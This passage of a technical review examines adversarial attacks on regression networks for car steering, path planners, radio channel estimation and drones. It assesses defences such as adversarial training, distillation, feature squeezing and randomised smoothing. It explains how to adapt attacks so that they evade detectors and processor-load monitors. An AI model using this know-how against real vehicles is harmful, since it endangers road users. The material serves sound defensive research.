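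For the fog experiment, the paper doesn't report the retrained networks' error on clear images. It also doesn't show whether ordinary generated fog, without the loss that targets the steering, would have worked just as well as training data. If so, the gain would come from exposing the network to bad weather rather than to an adversary. The researchers did not test distillation.

### Patches on cars and stop signs

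Chen and colleagues tested adversarial training against two attacks designed for more realistic conditions. One of them, CAP-Attack, the patch on the car in front, distorted the estimated distance much less after retraining. That result probably overstates the protection, because CAP-Attack is designed to keep adjusting while the car drives and couldn't do so in a test on stored frames.

The other attack, called RP2, puts a pattern on a stop sign, and the researchers used it against an object detector. Adversarial training did not improve the main detection score under RP2, which was 89.0% without retraining and between 82.0% and 87.8% after training on noise, other attacks or the mixture. Training on RP2 lowered the score against FGSM from 72.7% to 40.8%. These results are for detection, not regression, but they are a warning that training against one kind of attack can increase the damage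 from another.

Both tests altered recorded images digitally, so they left out the changes in lighting, distance and printing that would affect a real patch. The study did not include defensive distillation.

### Planners that choose from a list

Many newer driving systems plan a whole path instead of predicting a single steering angle. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacks four planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the highest. The attack, DERAIL, changes the camera image so that an unsafe path scores highest. These planners output a series of positions, but they choose it from a fixed set, so they have boundaries between options much as a classifier does.

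The researchers tried two versions of the attack. One altered the front camera image separately for each scene, by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. The other used a single patch for all scenes, placed digitally on nearby vehicles. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a collision that was the planner's fault. The rates without an attack differ because the two tests used different sets of scenes.

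| Planner | No attack | Altered image | No attack (patch test) | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch was much less effective than the altered images, and on GTRS-DP it hardly increased collisions. This is not surprising, because a universal patch has to work in many different scenes and covers only part of a vehicle.

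The attack's objective made a large difference to the collision rate, even with equal budgets and step counts. On DiffusionDrive, DERAIL caused collisions in 38.4% of scenes, compared with 21.0% for an earlier attack that tries to maximise the planner's training loss. A third attack, which only tries to disturb the planner's internal representation of the image, left the rate at 1.0%. Anyone who tested a defence with only the third attack would conclude that the planner needed no protection.

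On GTRS-Aug, raising the attack's budget from 2 to 8 brightness steps increased the collision rate from 30% to 51%, but a further increase to 32 steps brought it only to 54%. The planner can't choose anything worse than the worst path on its list, a limit that a regression network with a linear output doesn't have.

The paper's attack success rate is less informative than its collision rates. In one driving log, a random patch had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug but did not change the collision rate.

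The main results are for undefended planners, so they don't show what adversarial training or distillation would achieve. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a separate safety filter between the scores and the car's movements. Distillation would be easier to apply here than in a steering network, because the original method requires a softmax with a temperature, and a list of scores can go through one. But, as with classifiers, resetting the temperature would not change which option scores highest, so the same altered images would still fool the planner.

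## Is the resistance of distilled regression networks real?

The error of Catak and colleagues' distilled channel estimator barely changed under attacks that multiplied an undefended network's error by about eleven. The distilled network may be less sensitive, or the attacks may have missed harmful perturbations that exist. The published results suggest the second explanation for this network. The evidence on the distilled steering networks is more mixed.

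### Small gradients with and without robustness

Suppose a steering network rounds its output angle to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded angle the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient-sign attack has no direction to follow. But a perturbation that moves the unrounded angle by 0.5 also moves the rounded one by 0.5. Hiding the gradient while leaving the network vulnerable is called gradient masking. An attacker can defeat it here by computing a perturbation on the network without the rounding step and applying it to the full network.

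Suppose a second network depends on every pixel only a tenth as strongly as an ordinary network does. Its gradients are also small, but they are small everywhere. The network is therefore robust, since no perturbation within a modest budget can change the steering much.

For a smooth network, we can distinguish these cases by measuring the gradients along the straight line from the clean image to the perturbed one, whereas the gradient at the clean image alone isn't a reliable test. If a perturbation with an L2 norm of r shifts the output by Δ, the gradient's norm must reach at least Δ/r somewhere on that line.

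*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations such as rounding, which make gradients missing or incorrect. Others used randomness, or long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits the defenders had set.

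### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients. An iterated attack can reach any input that a one-step attack can, so it should do at least as much damage. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so damage should grow with ε. The table checks the distilled channel estimator for all five signs.

| Warning sign | Distilled channel estimator |
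|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats iterated attacks | Yes, at ε = 3.0 |
| A larger budget does no more damage | Yes, for BIM, PGD and MIM from ε = 0.5 |
| An attack without a budget fails | Yes, but it also failed on the undefended network |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Not tested |
| Random sampling finds harmful inputs that gradient attacks miss | Not tested |

The third sign counts for little here because the attack in question, a version of Carlini-Wagner, seems to have been faulty.

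A defence can also rely on masked gradients without showing any of the signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a published defence that adds random noise inside a classifier and passes all five checks for masked gradients. The noise raised accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6% under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 4 brightness steps out of 255. When the attack averaged 25 noisy gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without the noise. Averaging wouldn't help against distilled regression networks, which contain no such randomness, but the example shows why an attack has to suit the defence.

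Low success rates for a one-step attack are especially weak evidence of robustness. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation reduced the success rate of FGSM on handwritten digits from 88% to less than 1.5%. They correctly concluded that distillation worked against FGSM, but other attacks soon defeated it.

### An iterated attack that missed a worse input

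At ε = 3.0, one-step FGSM raised the distilled estimator's MSE to 0.0301, while BIM raised it only to 0.0292. The FGSM inputs lie within BIM's budget, so BIM missed inputs more harmful than the ones it found. The table therefore doesn't show the worst case, or even the worst that the researchers' own attacks could have found.

Subtracting the clean error from the error under attack makes the pattern clearer. The table below gives this rise in MSE, in thousandths, calculated from Catak and colleagues' published results.

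| ε | FGSM, no defence | FGSM, distilled | BIM, no defence | BIM, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.264 | 0.003 | 0.359 | 0.331 |
| 0.5 | 6.49 | 0.068 | 8.64 | 1.320 |
| 1.0 | 24.9 | 0.263 | 44.9 | 1.320 |
| 2.0 | 93.0 | 1.019 | 163.8 | 1.319 |
| 3.0 | 206.3 | 2.254 | 278.7 | 1.320 |

Any explanation has to account for three features of these numbers:

- From ε = 0.5 upwards, BIM raised the distilled network's error by the same amount each time, to within a millionth. PGD and MIM show the same pattern.
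- FGSM did about 90 times less damage to the distilled network than to the undefended one at every budget.
- At ε = 0.1, BIM did almost as much damage to the distilled network as to the undefended one.

Distillation gave almost no protection at ε = 0.1. At that budget, BIM did about 100 times as much damage as FGSM to the student, but only 1.4 times as much to the undefended network, so FGSM must have missed most of the student's sensitivity. The FGSM columns alone would suggest real robustness. Squared error grows roughly with the square of the output shift, so a student whose output shifts were nine or ten times smaller would produce the ratio in those columns.

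### Masked gradients or short steps?

The BIM column may be flat because the attack stopped at the same distance every time. An attack that takes 20 steps of 0.01 can't move any value by more than 0.2, so raising ε from 0.5 to 3.0 makes no difference to it. This limit wouldn't affect FGSM, because its single step always has size ε.

The size of the plateau fits this explanation. On the undefended network, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 increased BIM's damage 24-fold, so damage grew roughly with the square of the distance. On the student, the damage only quadrupled and then stopped growing. If the same relationship holds there, BIM moved the input about 0.2, twice as far as at ε = 0.1.

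The same attacks did steadily more damage to the undefended network as ε increased, with BIM's damage rising more than thirtyfold between ε = 0.5 and ε = 3.0. Short steps therefore can't have limited the attacks equally on both networks. The second experiment could still have used different settings, and Catak and colleagues state neither the step size nor the number of steps for either network.

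If the settings were the same, masked gradients are the more likely explanation. The student's error might have a small peak close to each clean input, where the iterated attacks get stuck, while larger errors lie further away. However, the attacks would have to reach the same peaks at all four budgets, which is plausible if the step size was fixed but unlikely if it grew with ε.

Short steps can't explain why FGSM was so weak on the student. Its direction must have been poor, or its perturbation smaller than stated. The attack may have measured the error from the student's own prediction instead of the true channel. The gradient of the squared error would then be zero at the clean input, and rounding errors would decide which way FGSM moves. BIM would recover after its first step, which matches its much better result at ε = 0.1. This is only a guess, but a fault like this in the attack could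 look like masked gradients in the network.

Short steps seem the best explanation for the plateau, but the cause of the weak FGSM results is unclear. A simple experiment, which needs no new attack, would test how much the attacks missed. It would multiply the perturbations that BIM found at ε = 0.1 by 30, which keeps them within the budget of 3.0, and feed the results to the student. In a linear network, the rise in squared error along a fixed direction grows at least in proportion to the distance, so the MSE would rise by at least 0.0099, more than seven times what BIM achieved. If the error grew with the square of the distance, the rise would be about 0.3, similar to that of the undefended network. The student isn't linear, so the true figure could be lower.

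The answer matters beyond this one study because researchers still propose defensive distillation for the same task. For example, *Hybrid transfer convolutional networks and defensive distillation* (Arvind, 2025) includes it in a design for secure channel estimation in 6G networks.

### A flat curve without the other signs

In Kuzlu and colleagues' 2.5 GHz room, the distilled beam-prediction network's error also hardly changed with the attack budget. But here the iterated attacks did slightly more damage than FGSM at every budget, as expected.

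The more likely problem is that this student was inaccurate to begin with, since its error was already about 2.6 thousandths under the weakest attack. A network that predicted the same beam for every user would also have a flat error curve. Comparing 2.6 thousandths with the error of always predicting the average beam would show how much the student still uses its input. This explanation doesn't apply to the channel estimator, whose student was slightly more accurate than the undefended network on clean signals.

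The distilled networks in the two 60 GHz scenarios behaved normally, in that their errors rose with the budget and BIM did more damage than FGSM at ε = 0.10. Distillation's gains against BIM at that budget are its most credible in the two radio studies, though stronger attacks might still reduce them.

### When an attack without a budget fails

When Tian and colleagues distilled the drone's network with λ = 0.1, the optimisation attack OTA succeeded on only 61% of images. OTA looks for a small perturbation but sets no upper limit on its size, so this low success rate is the third warning sign.

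At least some of those failures must come from the search. OTA needed to move the drone's outputs by τ = 0.25. If two images have outputs at least 0.5 apart, then every other image has outputs at least 0.25 away from one of them. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation could substitute that image, so the true success rate without a limit is 100% unless the student's outputs hardly vary.

OTA's small, limited steps may explain why it fell short. In the algorithm that Marcello gives, each step moves by 0.0001 times the gradient of the penalty, and the search takes 1,000 steps for each value of the constant c. If the model is linear with a gradient of norm g, and we ignore the transformation that keeps pixels valid, the attack can travel a distance of at most 0.1g, which shifts the output by 0.1g². The attack then counts as a success against a model with g = 2, whose output shifts by 0.4,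 but as a failure against one with g = 1.5, whose output shifts by 0.225. The second model is only a quarter less sensitive, and larger steps would defeat both.

This could also explain why distillation helped much more at λ = 0.1 than at 0.05 or 0.5. When an attack has barely enough steps, small differences in sensitivity between training runs can cause large changes in its success rate, so 0.1 need not be special. If the code also multiplies the gradient by c, as the attack's objective implies, a larger c would lengthen the steps and this explanation would be much weaker.

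### The case for real robustness

Two facts make it doubtful that distilled regression networks mask their gradients as distilled classifiers do. A linear output has no softmax to saturate, and gradient-sign attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so masking would stop them only if it made the gradient exactly zero or pointed it the wrong way.

The steering results also suggest that the students' gradients were still useful. Opt_uni and AdvGAN both depend on gradients from the driving network, and distillation did not stop either attack in Deng and colleagues' tests. If the gradients had been badly masked, these attacks should have failed too.

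Distillation may therefore really have made the steering networks somewhat less sensitive. A smoother function would explain why IT-FGSM, with its small perturbation budget, succeeded less often. But IT-FGSM took only five steps per image, compared with the 100 to 10,000 that Athalye and colleagues used, so it may have missed harmful inputs within that budget.

The channel estimator's student also has 6,977 parameters, the same number as the undefended network. A difference in parameter count therefore can't explain the student's apparent robustness, but matching the count doesn't make the attacks on the student any stronger.

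### A fair test of a distilled network

Carlini and Wagner defeated the original defence by working out why an existing attack failed and changing it accordingly. The same approach for regression would involve five checks:

1. **Measure the perturbations.** Run the same attack code with the same settings on the undefended network and the student, and record how far each perturbation actually moves the input.
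2. **Rebuild the attack against the student.** Use at least 100 steps of about ε/10, so that the attack can cross its whole budget several times. For a single output, push it directly up or down instead of raising the squared error. Start from several random points, from the FGSM result and from the best perturbation found at a smaller budget, then keep the worst result. The measured error can then never fall as the budget grows.
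3. **Search without gradients.** Change each input value slightly, measure how the error responds and use the results as an estimated gradient. Each estimate for the channel estimator takes about 8,600 runs of a very small network, which is affordable. The changes must be large enough to cross any small plateaus.
4. **Transfer perturbations from the teacher.** Aim well beyond the success threshold, so that a slightly weaker effect on the student still counts.
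5. **Remove the budget.** Keep raising ε until the attack can replace the whole input.

The results would have different meanings:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The original attacks moved inputs less far on the student | The published comparison was unfair and says little about distillation |
| The rebuilt attack damages both networks equally | The apparent resistance came from weak attacks |
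| Gradient-free or transferred perturbations do more damage than the rebuilt attack | The student's gradients are misleading, so its resistance is at least partly masking |
| The attack without a budget still fails | The search is faulty, and its other failures prove nothing |
| Every attack does less damage to the student, and its clean error is no higher | The student is probably more robust, by about the gap between the two error curves |

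A failed transfer from the teacher would be weak evidence of robustness, because perturbations transferred poorly between the steering networks even without a defence. Transfer from teacher to student should work better than transfer between unrelated networks, though, because the student imitates its teacher. Random sampling is a poor substitute for the third check, because random noise has almost no effect on inputs with thousands of values.

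Even the last row of the table could not prove robustness. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Zhai and colleagues came close to this standard when they tested their defence against newly trained generators, but that defence was adversarial training. The studies of distillation for steering, drones and radio report no comparable test.

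### Networks trained on one-step attacks

Adversarial training can also produce misleading gradients if all the training examples come from FGSM. The network then has to be accurate at only one perturbed point per input. It can do this by becoming less sensitive to perturbations, or by changing its gradient so that the FGSM perturbation is harmless.

For example, suppose a network has one input and an attacker may move it by 0.1. The squared error is 0.25 after a move to the right and 0.0004 after a move to the left. Before training, FGSM moves right. Training could remove the large error on the right, or it could instead change the error's slope at the starting point just enough that FGSM moves left. The error measured under FGSM falls from 0.25 to 0.0004 either way, but in the second case a move to the right still produces the large error.

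The first check for such a network is to compare FGSM with a many-step attack that starts from random points. Catak, Catak and Moldsvor's 2021 beam-prediction experiment used only FGSM, so its near-complete recovery after adversarial training may or may not reflect real resistance. Kuzlu and colleagues trained on iterated attacks as well. In the 2.5 GHz room, BIM did more than twice as much damage as FGSM to their adversarially trained network at ε = 0.10, so the network does not show the first warning sign, which is a single-step attack doing more damage than an iterated one.

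The adversarially trained steering networks don't seem to have masked gradients either, though they weren't very robust. After they were trained on IT-FGSM examples, Opt could still use their gradients to find harmful inputs, and it succeeded on at least 95% of images. The same is true of Arce and colleagues' network for wine scores, which was trained on one-step examples but still had a much larger error under PGD.

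Cascade adversarial training, a classifier defence that Athalye and colleagues studied, had the same weakness. It makes iterated adversarial examples against one network and adds them to the training data of a second, which also trains on one-step examples. This resembles the offline training that the steering and drone groups used. Athalye and colleagues found no masked gradients in the cascade defence, but its accuracy under attack was only 15% at ε = 0.015, while Madry and colleagues' online method kept 47% at about twice that ε.

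## Do other defences cover what these two miss?

Adversarial training and distillation both change the network to try to keep its predictions correct under attack. Deng and colleagues also tested two detectors, which flag suspected attacks without changing the network. One detector caught most of the universal and generator-made perturbations that the two main defences missed, but it also raised false alarms, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. Other researchers have penalised a regression network's sensitivity directly, or averaged its predictions over random noise to obtain a mathematical guarantee.

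### Watching the processor

In the steering study, the attacker runs malicious software inside the car. If that software computes perturbations on the car's graphics processor, a monitor might notice the extra load. IT-FGSM and Opt raised processor use by 17% to 36%, because both compute new gradients for every frame. Opt_uni, AdvGAN and AdvGAN_uni raised it by about 1%, since they only add a stored pattern or run a trained generator once.

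Opt also delayed each prediction by 0.10 to 0.24 seconds. A camera that records 20 frames a second delivers one every 0.05 seconds, so the attack was too slow to process every frame.

Load monitoring therefore adds little coverage. It detects the two attacks that distillation already weakens but misses the three that distillation doesn't stop. The researchers measured only the load. They set no alarm level and did not count how often ordinary changes in a car's workload would trigger an alarm. An attacker could also avoid the monitor by doing the attack's calculations on a separate device.

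### Comparing each frame with a simplified copy

Feature squeezing simplifies the input and checks whether the prediction changes. Deng and colleagues took two simplifications from *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which introduced the method for image classifiers. One rounds each colour value to 4 bits, or 16 levels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 block. If the predicted steering for either simplified copy differs from the prediction for the original frame by more than a set threshold, the system flags the frame as an attack.

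With a threshold of T = 0.01, the detector caught nearly all attacks on all three networks but also flagged 40% of clean frames. With T = 0.05, which the researchers consider the best setting, it caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean frames. Detection became much worse at higher thresholds, especially on VGG16.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a car, since at 20 frames a second it means one false alarm every second on average. Suppose an attacker alters 100 frames out of 100,000. The detector flags 78 of the altered frames and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. The system could wait for several alarms in a row, but neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms probably come in runs too. An alarm also doesn't supply the correct steering angle, so the car needs a safe way to respond.

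### Would a combination work?

No single defence stopped all five attacks, so Deng and colleagues advise builders to deploy several together, although they tested each defence only on its own.

Adding feature squeezing to a retrained network should help against an attacker who ignores the detector. AdvGAN still fools adversarially trained networks on nearly every image, but if the detector catches 78% of those attacks, successful ones go unnoticed on only about 22% of frames, or four a second. This assumes that retraining doesn't change the detection rate. A less sensitive network might also react less to squeezing, and T would then need adjusting.

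The original work on squeezing gives some support for combining defences. On handwritten digits, under a PGD attack stronger than the one used in training, an adversarially trained classifier was 14.84% accurate. An ordinary classifier reached 87.60% when every pixel was rounded to black or white, and using both defences together raised accuracy to 94.21%. However, the attack was not adapted to the rounding, and a road scene may not stay readable in pure black and white as a digit does.

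He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, used full knowledge of how feature squeezing and two other combined defences worked to defeat all three with small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with a 2-by-2 median filter was no harder to fool than one without it. Rounding to 3 bits forced the attacker to use perturbations about four times as large, but they were still too faint to see. A set of three independent detectors was barely harder to fool than the strongest detector alone, partly because the same adversarial examples often fooled several of them.

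The steering study left out this kind of attack because it takes 20 to 30 seconds per handwritten digit, too slow for a moving car. That is a fair reason for IT-FGSM and Opt, which work frame by frame, but not for a universal perturbation or a generator, which an attacker can spend days preparing. The attacker would add a term to the loss that pushes the steering prediction on the squeezed images to the same wrong value. The predictions would then agree, and the detector would miss the attack.

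Rounding may not do much to stop such an attack. With 16 levels, neighbouring levels are 0.067 apart, so a change of 0.01 moves only about 15% of pixel values to the next level. But each of those values jumps by 0.067, so the average change is still 0.01, and a linear network's output would shift by about as much as it would without rounding. The 78% detection rate is therefore best read as a result against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

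### Penalising sensitivity during training

Nguyen and Raff add a penalty to the training loss when small random changes to an input move the output too far:

(y − f(x))² + λ · average of (f(x) − f(x + δ))²

Here δ is a random perturbation and λ, which is unrelated to the λ used in distillation, sets the weight of the penalty. No penalty applies to a normal amount of change. For each training example, this amount is the difference between its true value and that of the most similar other example. If one house is worth $200,000 and its nearest match is worth $215,000, the prediction may move by up to $15,000 without penalty. The distance between the two examples determines the size of the random perturbations.

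The paper does not compare this stability regulariser with adversarial training. The closest method it tests is gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the loss gradient and approximates the same min-max objective as adversarial training. The table gives the mean squared error, with PGD limited to ε = 0.1.

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, stability | PGD, no defence | PGD, gradient | PGD, stability |
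|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 37.3 | 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 252 | 2,010 | 1,910 | 287 |
| Position of CT scans | 94 | 145 | 522 | 376 | 321 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.322 | 0.157 | 0.251 |
| Ship compressor decay | 0.00034 | 0.00031 | 0.0173 | 0.0142 | 0.0118 |
| Ship turbine decay | 0.00014 | 0.00016 | 0.0132 | 0.0133 | 0.0127 |

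The stability regulariser had the lowest error under attack on five of the six datasets, but not all five are good evidence of robustness. On the murder data, most of the gain also appears without an attack, so the regulariser mainly corrected a poor model. On the turbine data, the gain is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The house-price result is the most convincing, because the error under attack halved and the error without an attack hardly changed.

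In this study, combining the regulariser with gradient regularisation and a loss that gives outliers less weight beat the best single defence on only two of the six datasets.

The method may not work on camera images. These datasets have between 13 and 482 columns, and the networks have one hidden layer. Random noise hardly moved the steering of the simulated car that Wu and colleagues attacked, so a penalty based on random changes could be close to zero for a network that an attacker can easily fool.

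### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing changes how a trained network makes its predictions. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and averages the outputs:

g(x) = average of f(x + e)

The noise e is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ for each input value. If an attacker moves the input slightly, most noisy copies of the new input could also have come from the old one. The two averages therefore can't differ by much, provided the outputs don't vary too widely. The overlap between the two sets of copies depends only on σ and the L2 norm of the perturbation, which makes it possible to calculate a certificate. This is a radius around the input within which no perturbation can move the output beyond a chosen tolerance, or can do so only with a stated probability.

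Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, defined such a certificate for regression. Suppose a share p of the noisy predictions falls within the tolerance. Then at least a share P still does so under any perturbation whose L2 norm is at most

σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Take a steering network with σ = 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.3. If 99% of noisy predictions are acceptable and the user requires 90%, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 − 1.28), or about 0.26.

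That certificate covers a single noisy prediction. When a model averages many predictions, one extreme output can ruin the average. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, by Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, introduces α-smoothing, which sorts the outputs, discards a fraction α at each end and averages the rest. Suppose each of 50 predictions has a 90% chance of being acceptable. A plain average is certain to be acceptable only if all 50 are, which has a probability of 0.5%. With α = 0.2, the result is acceptable whenever no more than 10 are bad, which has a probability of 99%.

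The researchers tested α-smoothing on a network that estimates a camera's position from one photograph, with tolerances of 1 or 5 metres. Trimming lowered the certified median error at every perturbation size, though they report these errors only as curves. Some images received no certificate. The guarantee is fairly loose because it requires only 80% or 90% of predictions to be acceptable, and the researchers estimated p with 75% confidence.

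### Certificates that use the slope

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use more information about the noisy predictions than the share that is acceptable. Their certificate limits how far the averaged prediction can move from its own value on the clean input. In the simplest version, the radius is

σ · √ln(1 + t²/C)

where t is the tolerance and C the variance of the noisy predictions. A stronger version also uses the gradient of the averaged network.

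The table applies all four certificates to the steering example, assuming perfect estimates. The noisy predictions follow a normal curve around the correct angle with a standard deviation of 0.116, so 99% lie within 0.3 of it.

| Certificate | Radius |
|---|---|
| Single noisy prediction, 90% required | 0.26 |
| α-smoothing, 50 predictions, α = 0.2, 90% required | 0.32 |
| Variance only | 0.36 |
| Variance and gradient, if the network is linear | 0.64 |

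In the linear case, all the variation comes from the slope, and 0.64 is the exact distance at which the output moves by 0.3. Averaging leaves a linear network's outputs unchanged, so it doesn't make the network more robust. It helps networks whose outputs jump sharply between similar inputs.

Zhang and Frank compared their strongest certificate, which also uses known limits on the output, with α-smoothing on two tasks, using 100 images for each:

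| Task | Tolerance | Mean radius, α-smoothing | Mean radius, new certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of a rotated digit | 10 degrees | 0.120 | 0.210 |
| Age from a photograph of a face | 6 years | 0.817 | 2.152 |

On the age task, α-smoothing certified nothing for 59 of the 100 images. The new certificate's radius came from very strong noise, with a standard deviation of 0.75 on pixel values from 0 to 1. A predictor that gave every face the same age would have an unlimited radius, so a large radius is useful only if the predictions are accurate. The predictions were accurate on the digit task. With the new certificate, 95% of digits were certified at a radius of 0.15 and had a prediction within 10 degrees of the truth, compared with 39% for α-smoothing.

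In a further test on digits, the distance at which PGD succeeded averaged 3.4 times the certified radius, so the certificates were usually conservative. But for two of the 100 images, PGD succeeded inside the radius. The variance and gradient are estimated from a finite number of noisy runs, and the confidence limits become exact only as the number of runs approaches infinity.

Averaging can also fail when there are several good answers. If a driver could pass an obstacle on either side, the average of the two paths leads into it. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) addresses this by dividing the possible outputs into groups and trimming within each group.

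### Smoothing without a certificate

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, used smoothing as an ordinary defence and did not compute certificates. Their two models use another car's recent movements to predict where it will go, and each smoothed prediction is the average of 20 noisy runs. The attack could move the car's past positions by up to 1 metre. The table gives each model's average error in metres at the setting they recommend for it.

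| Model and traffic | Clean, plain | Clean, smoothed | Attacked, plain | Attacked, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 0.34 | 6.34 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 | 1.16 | 2.95 | 1.43 |

Smoothing helped in all four cases, but only slightly in one. In the first row, it almost tripled the clean error, which doesn't fit Schumann and colleagues' conclusion that smoothing reduces clean accuracy marginally at most. In the last row, the smoothed model's error was higher under a half-metre attack (1.56) than under a one-metre attack (1.43), which is one of the warning signs of a weak attack. One possible cause is that the researchers did not rebuild the attacks against the smoothed model.

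### Inside and outside the radius

Unlike a low attack success rate, a certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including universal perturbations, those made by generators and those not yet invented. In the digit experiment, no pattern with a norm of 0.15 could move more than 5% of the predictions by over 10 degrees, barring errors in the estimates. Masked gradients can't produce a false certificate, because the calculation doesn't depend on an attack failing.

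A certificate guarantees nothing about perturbations larger than its radius. The radii in the steering example are 0.26 to 0.64, but IT-FGSM's perturbations on the steering images can have an L2 norm of up to 2.2. A patch that changes 2% of the image by 0.5 has a norm of about 16, and AdvGAN's limit allows up to 67. The age result is more encouraging, because a radius of 2.15 on those smaller images covers any change of up to 0.019 per value, about twice IT-FGSM's limit. But no certificate described here comes close to covering every perturbation within AdvGAN's limit. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security for classifiers either.

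Certificates also take a lot of computation. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as the main weakness of randomised smoothing. At 20 frames a second, certifying each frame with 5,000 noisy runs, as in the age experiment, would require 100,000 runs a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that classifiers usually need training on noisy images before smoothing works well, which adds computation and lowers clean accuracy. Smoothing is therefore often combined with training on altered inputs, and Arce and colleagues show that adversarial training and randomised smoothing are both limiting cases of a single Bayesian model.

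| Defence | Universal and generator-made attacks | Other attacks | Cost | False alarms and clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Hardly any effect on steering | Weakens gradient-sign attacks | Several times the training time | No alarms; steering error 13% lower to 10% higher |
| Defensive distillation | Does not stop them on steering | Weakens gradient-sign and optimisation attacks | About twice the training time | No alarms; clean steering error not reported |
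| Load monitoring | Misses them | Notices IT-FGSM and Opt | Very low | False alarms not measured |
| Feature squeezing | Detects most if the attacker ignores it | Detects most if the attacker ignores it | Two extra predictions per frame | Flags 5% to 40% of clean frames |
| Stability regulariser | Not tested | Weakens FGSM and PGD on tables of data | 100 random samples per training example | No alarms; clean error 86% lower to 54% higher |
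| Smoothing with a certificate | Covers all within the radius, none beyond | Covers all within the radius, none beyond | Up to 5,000 predictions per input | No alarms; some inputs get no certificate |
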